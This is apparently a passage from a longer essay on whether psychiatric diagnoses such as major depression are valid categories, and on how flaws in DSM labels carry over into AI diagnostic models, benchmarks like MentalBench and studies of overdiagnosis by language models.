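Robins and Guze assumed that mental disorders are separate things, each with its own boundary. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Kendell and Jablensky, 2003) objects that their tests for validity can't establish this. Robins and Guze took a raised rate of a disorder among patients' relatives as strong evidence of a distinct illness. But tall people also have tall relatives, and there is no natural line between tall people and everyone else.

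Kendell and Jablensky propose a stricter test. If psychiatrists define a disorder by its symptoms, they should call it valid only after showing that a "zone of rarity" separates it from neighbouring disorders and from normality. For example, if depression and anxiety are separate disorders, a plot of everyone in a city by their symptoms of each should show two clusters of patients with few people between them. A few intermediate cases would not make a category invalid, just as Down's syndrome remains a valid category even though some people have only part of the extra chromosome. A disorder can also qualify if it is clearly distinct at a deeper level than symptoms, as Huntington's disease is because of its gene.

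Few psychiatric diagnoses meet the test for validity. Kendell and Jablensky wrote that even schizophrenia could not yet be called valid, although they stressed that researchers had mostly not done the studies that could detect a boundary. Later evidence has generally counted against boundaries. Aftab cites a 2020 meta-analysis of studies designed to tell categories from continua, in which results showing continuous variation were about five times as common as results showing a category. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* reports a survey in which 26% of respondents had more than five clinical symptoms. When the researchers moved the cut-off for counting a symptom by one point, the figure rose to 44%. The number of people fell smoothly as the number of symptoms rose, with no gap to mark where disorder might begin.

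A category without natural boundaries can still be useful. Kendell and Jablensky call a category useful if it gives nontrivial information about prognosis or treatment, or leads to testable claims about causes. They treat validity as all or nothing and the same everywhere, but usefulness as a matter of degree that depends on who is using the category. For example, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder helps staff on an acute ward decide who needs long-term medication. It helps less in a rehabilitation hostel, where staff mainly want to know which residents take their tablets and which upset the others.

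Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, had used "validity" and "clinical utility" as near synonyms. Kendell and Jablensky's narrower use of "validity" prevents people from mistaking a convenient category for a discovery. But they accept that high blood pressure shades into normal blood pressure without a gap, so hypertension would not count as a valid diagnosis, a conclusion few doctors would accept. Spitzer's broader use handles such cases better, as long as people state their purpose.

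### 227 ways to be depressed

The DSM's criteria for major depression show why a boundary might be hard to find. Since a patient needs at least five of the nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, the number of qualifying combinations follows from simple counting:

1. Five symptoms out of nine can occur in 126 combinations, six in 84, seven in 36, eight in 9 and all nine in 1, which makes 256.
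2. Some of these include neither low mood nor loss of interest. The other seven symptoms can supply five in 21 combinations, six in 7 and all seven in 1, which makes 29.
3. Subtracting 29 from 256 leaves 227.

Two patients who each meet five of the nine criteria for depression must share at least one, but they may share only one. For example, a man might have low mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and exhaustion, while a woman has lost interest in everything, feels worthless, can't concentrate, thinks about death and sleeps for twelve hours a day. The only criterion they share is disturbed sleep, and he sleeps too little while she sleeps too much. As *Depression sum-scores don't add up* points out, some pairs of patients with the diagnosis have no symptom in common.

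*Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) reports that counting such opposites and other compound symptoms separately raises the number of symptom combinations from 227 to as many as 10,377. The DSM offers labels such as "with melancholic features" to pick out more uniform groups. In the study, 1,053 patients with melancholic depression had 646 different symptom profiles, and 1,443 patients without it had 891. The ratio of profiles to patients was almost the same, so the label had not made the group more uniform.

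Many of the possible combinations occur. In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, Fried and Nesse (2015) examined 3,703 outpatients at the start of STAR*D, a large American trial of depression treatments. They found 1,030 symptom profiles, more than the 227 combinations that meet the DSM criteria, because they split some compound symptoms. Of these profiles, 501 each occurred in only one patient, and the most common occurred in 1.8% of patients. Fried and Nesse concluded that the results cast doubt on whether major depression is one consistent syndrome. Milder cases may account for some of the variety, since about a third of the trial's patients did not meet the DSM criteria when Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues scored their symptoms.

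Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, argue that researchers should ask how common each symptom combination is, as well as how many exist. Their data on depression covered 46,259 people, mostly from American veterans' health records. National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* reports that the ten most common combinations accounted for 55% of these people, and for 85% of those with generalised anxiety disorder in a separate dataset. Spiller and colleagues used a nine-item questionnaire that doesn't separate insomnia from oversleeping, which partly explains why their results look tidier than Fried and Nesse's. Even so, 45% of the people with depression had less common combinations, and Spiller and colleagues warn that research findings may not apply well to them.

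Varied symptoms don't by themselves discredit a diagnosis. Some patients with general paresis were grandiose and others forgetful, but all had syphilis. The variety in depression is more troubling because nobody has found a shared cause that would justify giving the same diagnosis to someone who can't sleep and someone who can't get up.

### Natural, practical and cluster kinds

Whether cases of depression must share a cause for the diagnosis to be valid depends on what sort of category a diagnosis is supposed to be. Philosophers call a group a natural kind if it reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. Gold is the standard example, because every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does. If diagnoses are natural kinds, there is one correct way to divide up mental illness, and a category is valid only if it matches a division that exists in nature. General paresis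 comes close to this standard, but very few conditions still in the DSM do.

The psychologist Peter Zachar argues that psychiatric categories are practical kinds, stable patterns that people pick out because doing so helps them. Pies and Ruffalo adopt this view in *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, published in Psychiatric Times. They hold that an illness doesn't depend on anyone classifying it, so a man alone on a desert island who hears voices ordering him about is ill even though nobody is there to call it schizophrenia. But several ways of grouping such people may be valid at once, because an emergency doctor and a geneticist need different things from a category.

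A third view, which the philosopher Richard Boyd developed with biological species in mind, is that a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Most tigers have stripes and four legs, but a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. A diagnosis could be valid in this sense even if it had no essential symptom and no sharp boundary, but researchers would have to show that a mechanism holds its symptoms together. For example, insomnia might cause exhaustion, which makes it hard to concentrate at work and leads to worry and more insomnia.

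The cluster view suits depression best because it allows for varied symptoms but still requires an explanation of why they occur together. Under this view, a committee could not make the category valid just by agreeing on a list of symptoms.

### The defence of existing diagnoses

Pies and Ruffalo concede to critics that many DSM diagnoses, including major depression, have low or marginal reliability, and that the vast majority have no specific biological marker. They defend diagnosis on the grounds that it can predict outcomes. Researchers found that a diagnosis of schizophrenia predicted how patients would be doing 13 years later and usually did not change. A diagnosis of bipolar disorder may give a patient an explanation for years of violent mood swings, and lithium may then transform her life.

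Pies and Ruffalo also compare psychiatry with neurology. No scan or blood test can reliably diagnose migraine, so doctors identify it from what patients tell them, but hardly anyone says that migraine is just a label. Critics reply that saying depression causes low mood is circular if depression means having low mood and similar symptoms. Pies and Ruffalo answer that the diagnosis refers to an underlying state, even if nobody yet knows what that state is. Telling a tired patient that she is depressed is informative because her tiredness could have another explanation, such as a viral infection.

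This is a strong defence of the diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which are very useful for predicting what will happen to a patient and deciding what to prescribe. It is a weaker defence of the diagnosis of major depression, which is less useful for both. Kendell and Jablensky point out that existing diagnoses have another advantage, because a category becomes more useful as research on it accumulates. So a psychiatrist who replaced the diagnosis of depression with a better one would at first have fewer trials to consult.

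### HiTOP, RDoC and symptom networks

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) replaces yes-or-no diagnoses with scores. Its developers ask large numbers of people about their symptoms and use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together. Low mood, loss of pleasure and constant worry form a dimension called Distress, while phobias and similar reactions form one called Fear. These two dimensions are correlated, so HiTOP places both under a broader "internalising" dimension. Someone who would receive three DSM diagnoses instead gets one profile, with high scores on some dimensions and low scores on others.

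In *Reconstructing Psychopathology*, Forbes, Baillie and colleagues (2025) regrouped the DSM's symptoms statistically, without assuming that its diagnoses were correct. Some of the disorders they checked formed coherent syndromes, while others were notably heterogeneous. Aftab reports that in their survey of 14,762 people, the symptoms of major depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD did not group together as they do in the DSM. PTSD was among the most reliable diagnoses in the field trials, so clinicians can evidently agree about who meets its criteria even though its symptoms don't form a single statistical cluster.

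The main objection to HiTOP is that it relies on questionnaires written with the DSM in mind. Ghosh, McVicar and colleagues (2022) argue in *What can we learn about the psychiatric diagnostic categories* that it therefore carries over some of the manual's faults. No statistical method can find a symptom that nobody asked about. If the DSM omitted loneliness, for instance, a survey of DSM symptoms would omit it too. Ghosh and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using software to sort 10,933 people's online posts about mental illness. The software produced four clusters that overlapped so much they were barely distinct. This is only weak evidence against categories in general, because the diagnoses were self-reported and the posts came from a single website.

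The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) start from basic functions such as responding to threats or rewards. A researcher might recruit everyone at a clinic who gets little pleasure from anything, whether their diagnosis is depression or schizophrenia, and measure how their brains respond to winning money. If the same circuit is underactive in both groups, it may be a better target for a drug than either diagnosis. But RDoC is a research programme and doesn't give clinicians a list of disorders to diagnose.

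Decades of biological research have produced few tests that help in the clinic. *Framework for Brain-Derived Dimensions of Psychopathology* (2025) groups symptoms by whether they occur together and share brain mechanisms. For eating problems, the correlation was 0.34 in the data used to build the model but only 0.15 in a second sample. A correlation of 0.15 explains about 2% of the variation between people, which may interest scientists but is too little to help doctors diagnose patients.

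Network researchers question the assumption that a disorder's symptoms have a single underlying cause. On their view, symptoms cause one another, and a disorder is a group of symptoms that keep each other going. In *The Small World of Psychopathology* (2011), Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues built a network from the overlaps between symptom lists in DSM-IV. Half the symptoms were connected, and disorders that were closer together in the network were more likely to occur in the same person. Insomnia, for example, could connect depression with generalised anxiety, because it is a symptom of both.

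That network came from the manual, so it could not show whether the manual was right. *The Network Structure of Symptoms of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (Boschloo, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2015) instead used survey data from 34,653 people to connect 120 symptoms. But it used only one set of answers from each person, so it can't show whether sleeplessness causes worry or the reverse. Studies that question people repeatedly, or treat one symptom and watch the others, would be better evidence.

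None of the three is ready to replace the DSM, and they may serve different purposes. Fried (2026) argues in *JAMA Psychiatry* that no single classification will best serve clinicians, researchers and policymakers alike, a position close to Wang's pluralism.

### Does HiTOP avoid value judgements?

Aftab, who belongs to the HiTOP consortium, concludes that HiTOP moves value judgements in psychiatry elsewhere without eliminating them. HiTOP comes from statistics instead of a committee's opinion of what is harmful. Its core model shows which symptoms occur together but leaves open whether any of them are pathological, so Boorse and Wakefield could both accept it while disagreeing about what a disorder is. Clinicians would still have to decide whom to treat, as with the scales once proposed for personality disorders.

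Researchers also make value judgements earlier, when they choose what to ask. Aftab acknowledges that HiTOP covers whatever clinicians have traditionally paid attention to, and that this reflects their interests and blind spots. Suppose psychologists had built such a model in 1965 and included questions about same-sex attraction. Factor analysis might have found a strong correlation between the answers and distress, because of how gay people were treated, but it could not have shown that the questions didn't belong in a survey of mental illness.

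The meaning of an answer can also depend on the person's circumstances. Aftab's example is trouble with the law, which raises a person's score for antagonistic behaviour. A Black man and an equally peaceable white man may get different scores where the police stop Black people more often. Researchers can check for this statistically, but only if they think to look.

HiTOP still has an advantage over the DSM because its developers separate the description of symptoms from the decision about whom to treat. A critic can therefore accept the description and dispute the decision. The DSM's criteria for depression use a single threshold for both. But if a hospital turned HiTOP scores into categories, its cut-off could be as hidden as the one behind a diagnosis code.

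### Valid for a chosen purpose

A category could pass every test of validity and still not be a disorder. Left-handedness is easy to recognise, usually lasts for life and runs in families, and relatively few people fall between left-handed and right-handed. It would do better on several of Robins and Guze's tests than many entries in the DSM, but nobody thinks it belongs there, because it isn't bad for people or worth treating.

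Values also affect validity through the choice of purpose. Kendell and Jablensky compare two definitions of schizophrenia. The narrow one in DSM-IV is better at predicting how patients will fare, partly because it requires the illness to have lasted some time already. A much broader one, which includes related conditions, is better for studying inheritance. Studies can test both claims, but they cannot show whether predicting outcomes matters more than understanding inheritance. A manual that contains only one definition has to favour one of these purposes.

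The same applies to major depression. A broad category may suit a screening service, because people who can't sleep and people who can't get up both need to see a clinician. But a company testing a drug that acts on sleep would do better to separate them. The American Psychiatric Association, which published plans in 2026 for the next DSM, will have to decide how far one manual can serve both purposes. A developer who trains a model on existing diagnoses usually accepts the manual's choice of purpose and any errors in its categories.

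## How category errors reach model outputs

Developers of diagnostic AI usually train a model on people whom clinicians have already diagnosed, then test it on others diagnosed the same way. Van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, argues that a psychiatric model built like this inherits the faults of the DSM's categories, and that a high test score can't rule those faults out.

One of her examples is a model that classifies brain scans as coming from healthy people or people with major depression, with an accuracy of 79% to 83%. That figure measures only how often the model's classifications matched the psychiatrists' diagnoses.

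### Van Oosterzee's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The labels in a psychiatric model's training data are usually DSM diagnoses.
2. The model learns to imitate the clinicians who made those diagnoses, so van Oosterzee calls it an "expert mimicry" system.
3. Many DSM diagnoses have low validity. They describe symptoms but predict little about how a patient will fare or which treatment will work.
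4. A model that reproduces a diagnosis therefore gives the patient the same category, with the same poor predictions, as the clinician would have.
5. The model might have found something deeper, such as a disease mechanism. To check, researchers would need a second set of labels recording who has the mechanism, and nobody knows what the mechanisms are.
6. High accuracy therefore shows that the model imitates clinicians well, not that the category is valid.

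The same method works for cancer because its categories are better. Doctors can learn a good deal from a breast cancer's type about its likely course and which treatments will help, so a model that assigns the type quickly and cheaply is useful.

Van Oosterzee also concludes that models trained on DSM labels won't really benefit patients, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is already fairly cheap. This is less convincing because many people may not have access to a psychiatrist. Minerva and Giubilini (2023), in *Is AI the Future of Mental Healthcare?*, cite a worldwide shortage of 4.3 million mental health workers. Someone who can't get an appointment with a psychiatrist might benefit even from a model that only imitates one.

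### Label noise and construct error

Van Oosterzee also claims that a model can never be more valid than the diagnoses it was trained on. One objection is that a model can average out individual clinicians' mistakes.

Suppose three clinicians assess the same patient, and each has an 80% chance of applying the DSM's criteria correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time:

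*0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896*

A model trained on thousands of diagnoses can similarly learn how clinicians usually label people with certain symptoms, and one clinician's slip has little effect on it. The model may then apply the category more accurately than the clinicians it learned from. Van Oosterzee describes the reliability of DSM diagnoses as generally acceptable, but the kappa of 0.28 for major depression in the DSM-5 field trials suggests there is a lot of noise to remove.

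Averaging works only if the mistakes are independent. If all the clinicians in a city tend to overlook depression in men, the majority will overlook it too.

Averaging also doesn't remove construct error, which lies in the category itself. As van Oosterzee puts it, "It is not possible to 'clean' low validity." Van Oosterzee's discussion of eating disorders provides an example. Older DSM criteria defined anorexia and bulimia so strictly that between 40% and 90% of eating disorder diagnoses were "not otherwise specified". People in this leftover group had such varied symptoms that the diagnosis did little to help clinicians predict outcomes or choose treatments. The diagnosis was especially common among men, older people, minorities and the poor. Even if a model learned to assign the leftover label perfectly and a thousand clinicians agreed with it, the label would be no more informative.

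### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how a category's errors combine with a model's. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have some condition that really exists, and that a diagnostic category picks it out imperfectly. The category's sensitivity, the proportion of people with the condition whom it includes, is 0.7. Its specificity, the proportion of people without the condition whom it leaves out, is 0.9. Even if clinicians apply the category without a single mistake, they get this result:

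| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the category | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Not in the category | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A developer now trains a model to reproduce the category. The model flags 90% of the people in the category and 5% of those outside it. Assume for now that its errors depend only on the category, so that it treats the 140 and the 80 alike, and the 60 and the 720 alike. Then it flags:

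- 0.9 × 140 + 0.05 × 60 = 129 people who have the condition
- 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 720 = 108 people who don't have it

The model's sensitivity for the condition is 129/200, or 0.645, and its specificity is 692/800, or 0.865. Its positive predictive value, the proportion of flagged people who have the condition, is 129/237, or about 0.54.

| | Category against condition | Model against category | Model against condition |
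|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.645 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.865 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The developer can calculate only the middle column, because the test data contain only the category. They would report an accuracy of 94%, though nearly half of the people the model flags don't have the condition. Even if the model predicted the category perfectly, its positive predictive value for the condition would rise only to 0.64.

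A model that detected the condition perfectly would agree with the category for only 140 + 720 = 860 people, so it would score 86% on the developer's test. A developer who chose between the two models by their scores would reject the perfect one. Van Oosterzee describes the same problem, in which a model that found the correct underlying pattern would get a low accuracy score because the test would count each of the clinicians' errors against it.

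The assumption about the model's errors matters because people who have the condition but fall outside the category may resemble those inside it, and the model might flag them for that reason. Suppose it still flags 39 people outside the category, but 30 of them are among the 60 whom the category missed. Its scores on the developer's test stay the same, but it now finds 126 + 30 = 156 of the 200 people with the condition. Its sensitivity is 0.78 and its positive predictive value is 0.66, both better than the category's own.

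So a model can be more valid than its labels, although van Oosterzee says it never can. Van Oosterzee is right, though, that test scores can't show when it is. The two versions of this model have identical scores, and only someone who knew who had the condition could tell which was more valid.

### When there is no agreed condition

In that example, someone could in principle discover who has the condition, as doctors eventually did with general paresis. A dispute about values is worse because no such discovery would settle it.

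Suppose 1,000 adults have each lost someone close to them. Fifty have grieved intensely for more than twelve months, and another hundred for between six and twelve. A model applies the twelve-month rule of DSM-5-TR perfectly and diagnoses prolonged grief disorder in the fifty. Three people then calculate how well the model did. One accepts the twelve-month rule, one prefers the six-month rule of ICD-11, and one thinks grief is never an illness.

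| Who is ill? | True cases | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People grieving for over twelve months | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People grieving for over six months | 150 | 33% | 100% | 90% |
| Nobody | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 95% |

All three could agree on how long each person has grieved and how likely each is to recover and still get different figures, so more data would not resolve the difference. The third of them gets an accuracy of 95% despite believing that every diagnosis the model made was wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone when few people have a diagnosis. A developer who publishes only one row of this table takes a side in the dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

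Differing category lists cause a milder version of this problem in research on "cognitive distortions", habits of thought such as catastrophising that therapists help patients to change. *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reviews 38 studies of software that finds these habits in text. Some of the datasets have 5 categories and others have 15, and only some researchers split "jumping to conclusions" into "mind reading" and "fortune telling". According to the survey, such differences make results hard to compare. These researchers could agree on a list, since their lists mostly differ in detail and wording, whereas the people who disagree about grief would first have to settle whether the fifty are ill.

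### MentalBench: cases and answers from one graph

Most earlier tests of how well language models diagnose mental disorders relied on social media posts, and often on users' own reports of their diagnoses. In *MENTALBENCH* (February 2026), Song, Kang and colleagues instead took both the cases and the answers from the DSM. They worked with psychiatrists to turn the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a graph called MentalKG, which contains 84 symptoms and 87 sets of rules for telling one disorder from another, such as depression from bipolar disorder.

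To produce a case, their software picks a disorder and samples some of its symptoms from the graph. It adds details such as the patient's age, and a language model writes the result up in 150 to 200 words without naming the diagnosis. The correct answer is the one that the graph supplied, so nobody has to diagnose the finished case. Song and colleagues made 24,750 cases of four kinds:

- 1,725 medical charts, in which the patient meets all the criteria for one disorder
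- 3,450 self-reports, in which the patient mentions the main symptoms but too few for a diagnosis
- 6,525 ambiguous cases, in which two disorders remain plausible and the model must name both
- 13,050 resolvable cases, in which two disorders seem plausible but a further detail rules one out

Every case came with four possible diagnoses. For charts and self-reports, the models had to choose one. For the other two kinds, they could choose one or more, and an answer counted only if it matched the key exactly. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

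| Model | Charts | Self-reports | Ambiguous | Resolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 22.5 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 15.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 88.2 | 35.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85.3 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 89.7 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 2.5 |

All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released better ones, so the ranking is less interesting than the pattern of errors. A model that nearly always names two disorders will do well on ambiguous cases and terribly on resolvable ones, and the smallest model did roughly this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do the opposite. The models scored considerably higher when Song and colleagues told them that each resolvable case had only one correct answer. Evidently, they could apply many of the criteria but were bad at judging how many diagnoses to give.

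The low score on ambiguous cases depends partly on what counts as a right answer. The answer key requires both disorders because both are plausible. A psychiatrist might think that the patient has only one of them, and that a few more questions would show which. A model that named only the more likely disorder would get no credit.

A patient in one of the self-reports might mention only three symptoms of depression, and the answer key would still list major depressive disorder, although DSM-5 requires five. Song and colleagues had a good reason for this, since real patients often leave symptoms out. But a score of 91% on these cases measures how well a model guesses which disorder the software started with, rather than how strictly it applies DSM-5.

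MentalBench has very little label noise because each diagnosis is set before its case is written. For the same reason, it measures only agreement with DSM-5 and can't detect a construct error in the manual. DSM-5 treats hopelessness as an example of low mood, not a separate symptom, so a graph that follows the manual will count the two as one symptom. If that is a mistake, the answer key will repeat it. Two psychiatrists gave a sample of 220 cases an average rating of 4.44 out of 5 for diagnostic validity, which is evidence that the cases are good examples of DSM-5 disorders, but not that DSM-5's boundaries are in the right places.

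### Guided reasoning and decision trees

Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, used 1,339 conversations between clinicians and patients to test whether a language model diagnoses better when it has to follow the DSM-5 step by step. Their method makes the model list the patient's symptoms, find the three closest disorders in a DSM-5 graph, check the criteria and exclusions for each, and then give a diagnosis.

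The accuracy of one medical model, OpenBioLLM, rose from 0.31 with a direct instruction to 0.76 with the guided method. A version of Google's Gemini improved from 0.79 to 0.88, and a version of Claude only from 0.75 to 0.77. The direct instructions also included the DSM-5 criteria, so the improvement came from making the models apply those criteria in order.

Yuan and colleagues produced the reference diagnoses by having GPT-4o-mini apply the DSM-5 criteria to the experts' symptom notes that came with the conversations. They chose GPT-4o-mini because it had come closest to the experts' ratings of depression severity and suicide risk, which is not quite the same task as diagnosis. An accuracy of 0.76 therefore means that OpenBioLLM's diagnoses matched GPT-4o-mini's about three quarters of the time. It does not measure whether GPT-4o-mini applied the criteria correctly, or how well the criteria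 describe the patient's actual condition.

The researchers also scored each diagnosis for confidence, partly by checking whether the reasoning followed DSM-5's rules. In one example, a model diagnosed major depression in someone who had four symptoms but neither of the two core ones, and the diagnosis scored only 0.29. This is a sensible way to catch a model that departs from the manual, but it would also give a low score to one that departed for a good reason.

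Yuan and colleagues then tried the method on 235 conversations, mostly about physical illnesses such as asthma and pneumonia, that already had an answer key. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.69 and Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.75. This result makes it more likely that the method improves reasoning in general, but it has no bearing on whether the DSM's categories are valid.

Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, studied overdiagnosis by testing three GPT models on cases from a DSM-5-TR casebook. They compared asking the models directly for diagnoses with using decision trees from a DSM-5-TR handbook. Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, explains that the researchers turned the trees into yes-or-no questions, and the model's answers determined the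 path to a diagnosis.

When asked directly, GPT-4o found 76.7% of the casebook's diagnoses, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it proposed were in the casebook. With the decision trees, 65.3% of its proposed diagnoses matched the casebook's, though it found slightly fewer of the casebook's diagnoses (70.9%). The trees mainly stopped the model from adding extra disorders.

The same group tested newer models on 106 cases from the casebook in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (June 2026). The casebook lists 163 diagnoses for these cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed 257, of which 124 matched. OpenAI's o3-pro, which works through a problem before answering, proposed 183, of which 135 matched. Making the models compare their diagnoses in pairs and drop any that another explained better also reduced the number of unmatched diagnoses.

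One case in the book had no diagnosis, but every model gave at least one. Sarma and colleagues had told the models that each case described a patient with "one or more" diagnoses. The result shows that the models answered in line with a false statement in the question, so it isn't good evidence that they tend to find illness everywhere. A fair test would have allowed them to answer "none".

Both studies measure agreement with the casebook's authors, experts who applied DSM-5-TR to examples they had written for teaching. This is a better standard than agreement with another model. But the cases, the answers and the decision trees all come from the DSM or its companion books, so "overdiagnosis" here means giving more diagnoses than the casebook does. Sarma told Dolan that diagnosing written cases is much easier than diagnosing real patients, and that he expected the models to do much worse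 in practice.

Critics of the DSM often use "overdiagnosis" to mean that the manual itself counts too many people as ill. Minerva and Giubilini suggest that better algorithms could solve problems of overdiagnosis. The decision trees support this claim if the problem is that a model adds disorders the manual would rule out. But if the problem is that DSM-5 allows a diagnosis of depression five weeks after a husband's death, a better algorithm will make that diagnosis more consistently. Minerva and Giubilini argue more convincingly that people should compare the harm from an AI's false positives with the harm from both kinds of error by human therapists. But as the grief example shows, this comparison requires agreement about which diagnoses are errors.

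### Brain scans as independent evidence

Clinicians diagnose depression from symptoms, so a language model that gives the same diagnosis from a patient's account of her symptoms has only followed the same rules. Brain scans play no part in the diagnosis, so if a model could reliably predict from scans who had been diagnosed, the category would correspond to something besides its listed symptoms. Robins and Guze would have counted this as laboratory evidence for the category.

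The best objection to van Oosterzee's fifth step is that agreement between two independent methods is evidence, even if neither is certain. Doctors in 1906 did not know for certain which patients had general paresis, but they still learned something when a blood test for syphilis came out positive in most of the patients they had diagnosed with the disease. Such evidence needs careful handling, because depressed patients often take antidepressants and a model might detect the drug's effects instead of the illness. But van Oosterzee goes too far in writing that researchers would never know whether they had found a pattern that validated a diagnosis.

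For depression, the evidence has so far been disappointing. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (2024), Winter, Blanke and colleagues studied 856 people with current or past depression and 945 healthy people in two German cities. They trained and tested four million models on several kinds of brain scan and a genetic risk score. Average accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, while guessing would give about 50%. Combining different kinds of scan didn't help, and neither did dividing people by age, sex or treatment.

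Winter and colleagues also checked whether label noise could explain this. In the 2023 preprint, they assumed a reliability of 0.28 for the diagnosis, the DSM-5 field trials' figure for depression, and calculated how well the models would have done with perfectly reliable diagnoses. According to the published version, performance did not significantly improve. The correction probably assumed too much noise, because they had diagnosed people with structured interviews, which tend to be more reliable than the ordinary interviews in the field trials.

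A larger study did no better. In *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (2025), Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues used detailed measurements of the brain's surface from 7,012 people at 31 sites. Their two kinds of model were 51% and 53% accurate when tested on sites left out of the training data. Accuracy rose to 58% and 55% when the training and test data both included people from every site, apparently because the models had picked up differences between the sites. The paper also cites an earlier model that reached 75% in a small sample but only 54% in a large British database. Small samples may explain some of the higher accuracies reported in this field, possibly including the 79% to 83% in van Oosterzee's example.

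One would expect these failures if major depression were several conditions under one name, but they don't prove that it is. It might be a single condition that these scans can't detect. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues measured only brain structure and leave open whether other scans would do better. Some researchers have begun looking for subtypes instead. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, for example, describes variety within the diagnosis as a major obstacle to better treatment.

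### Predicting outcomes instead of diagnoses

Van Oosterzee's remedy is to train models to predict what will happen to a patient rather than which diagnosis a clinician would give. One of her examples is a neural network that estimates suicide risk from Facebook posts. Researchers could later check which people had attempted suicide, which would give them the second set of labels her fifth step requires. Another example is a model that uses genetic and other data to choose an antidepressant, which researchers can test by checking whether patients improve.

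She thinks replacing DSM diagnoses with HiTOP scores would not be enough, because the scores also come from symptoms and would not give researchers an independent check on a model. The Research Domain Criteria might eventually provide one, but she thinks this could take decades.

Predicting outcomes would also help in disputes about values. The three people who disagreed about prolonged grief disorder could agree on how well a model predicted who would still be unable to work a year later, but they would also have to agree that being able to work was the right thing to predict. A drug might leave a patient calmer but unable to feel much, and somebody would have to decide whether she had got better. The value judgement remains, but it is easier to see in "back at work within a year" than in the name of a disorder.

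### Feedback

A model's diagnoses might also affect patients and, through them, the category the model relies on. The philosopher Ian Hacking called one version of this a "looping effect". People, unlike minerals, can learn how others have classified them and change in response, and experts may then have to revise their description of the category.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. American therapists began diagnosing it much more often in the 1970s and 1980s. Patients learned from therapists, books and television how a person with the condition was supposed to behave, and many came to behave that way. Clinicians then took this behaviour as typical of the condition. Hacking's account fits the history well, though it is hard to prove how much of the increase came from the diagnosis and how much from better recognition of people who were already ill.

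An AI system could start a similar loop. Minerva and Giubilini discuss software that treats a sudden drop in someone's physical activity as a possible symptom of depression and advises them to seek help. Suppose a woman gets such a message after a few lazy weeks. She reads about depression, starts to notice her tiredness and poor concentration, and describes them to her doctor in the words she has read. The doctor diagnoses depression, and the software seems to have been right. She may have been depressed all along, in which case the message helped her, but her medical record would look the same in both cases.

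Another feedback loop could run through the records. If a hospital's software suggests diagnoses and busy clinicians accept them, the records will contain the software's errors, and a developer may later train a new model on those records. In the worked example, the category's positive predictive value for the condition was 0.64 and the model's was 0.54. Suppose the hospital records the model's diagnoses without correcting any, and a second model learns to reproduce them with the same sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.95. It will flag about 120 people who have the condition and 132 who don't, so its positive predictive value will be 0.48. But its accuracy on the developer's test will still be 94%, because the test data will also contain the first model's errors.

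Researchers have already built parts of this second loop. Yuan and colleagues scored their models against another model's diagnoses, and the survey by Sage and colleagues includes a Korean dataset of 108,717 items labelled by language models. But these are research datasets, and their makers explain where the labels came from.

The rest is conjecture, because none of these studies followed an AI system's diagnosis into a patient's record and then into another model's training data, or measured how often clinicians correct such diagnoses. Van Oosterzee predicts that models trained on DSM labels will "further lock in an already rigid healthcare system". This is plausible because insurers and researchers already depend on the same labels, but she offers no measurements. If clinicians corrected most of the errors, the second model in the example might be no worse than the first. Developers could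 find out only if the records showed which diagnoses came from software.

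## Who chooses the classification

The intake assistant assessed the woman who gave up her garden by DSM-5 criteria, and the code F32.2 came from an official list. Other people had chosen the criteria and the list, mostly years before she described her symptoms.

### The choices behind one code

| Who decides | What they decided in her case | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychiatric Association | Five symptoms out of nine, for two weeks, make a depressive episode | The criteria, and which disorders are in the manual |
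| WHO | Depressive episodes have their own group of codes, F32 | The international categories and their arrangement |
| Two federal agencies, the CDC and CMS | The American edition includes F32.2 | Individual codes and their titles, every year |
| US health department and Congress | Insurance claims must use ICD-10-CM | Which classification the law requires |
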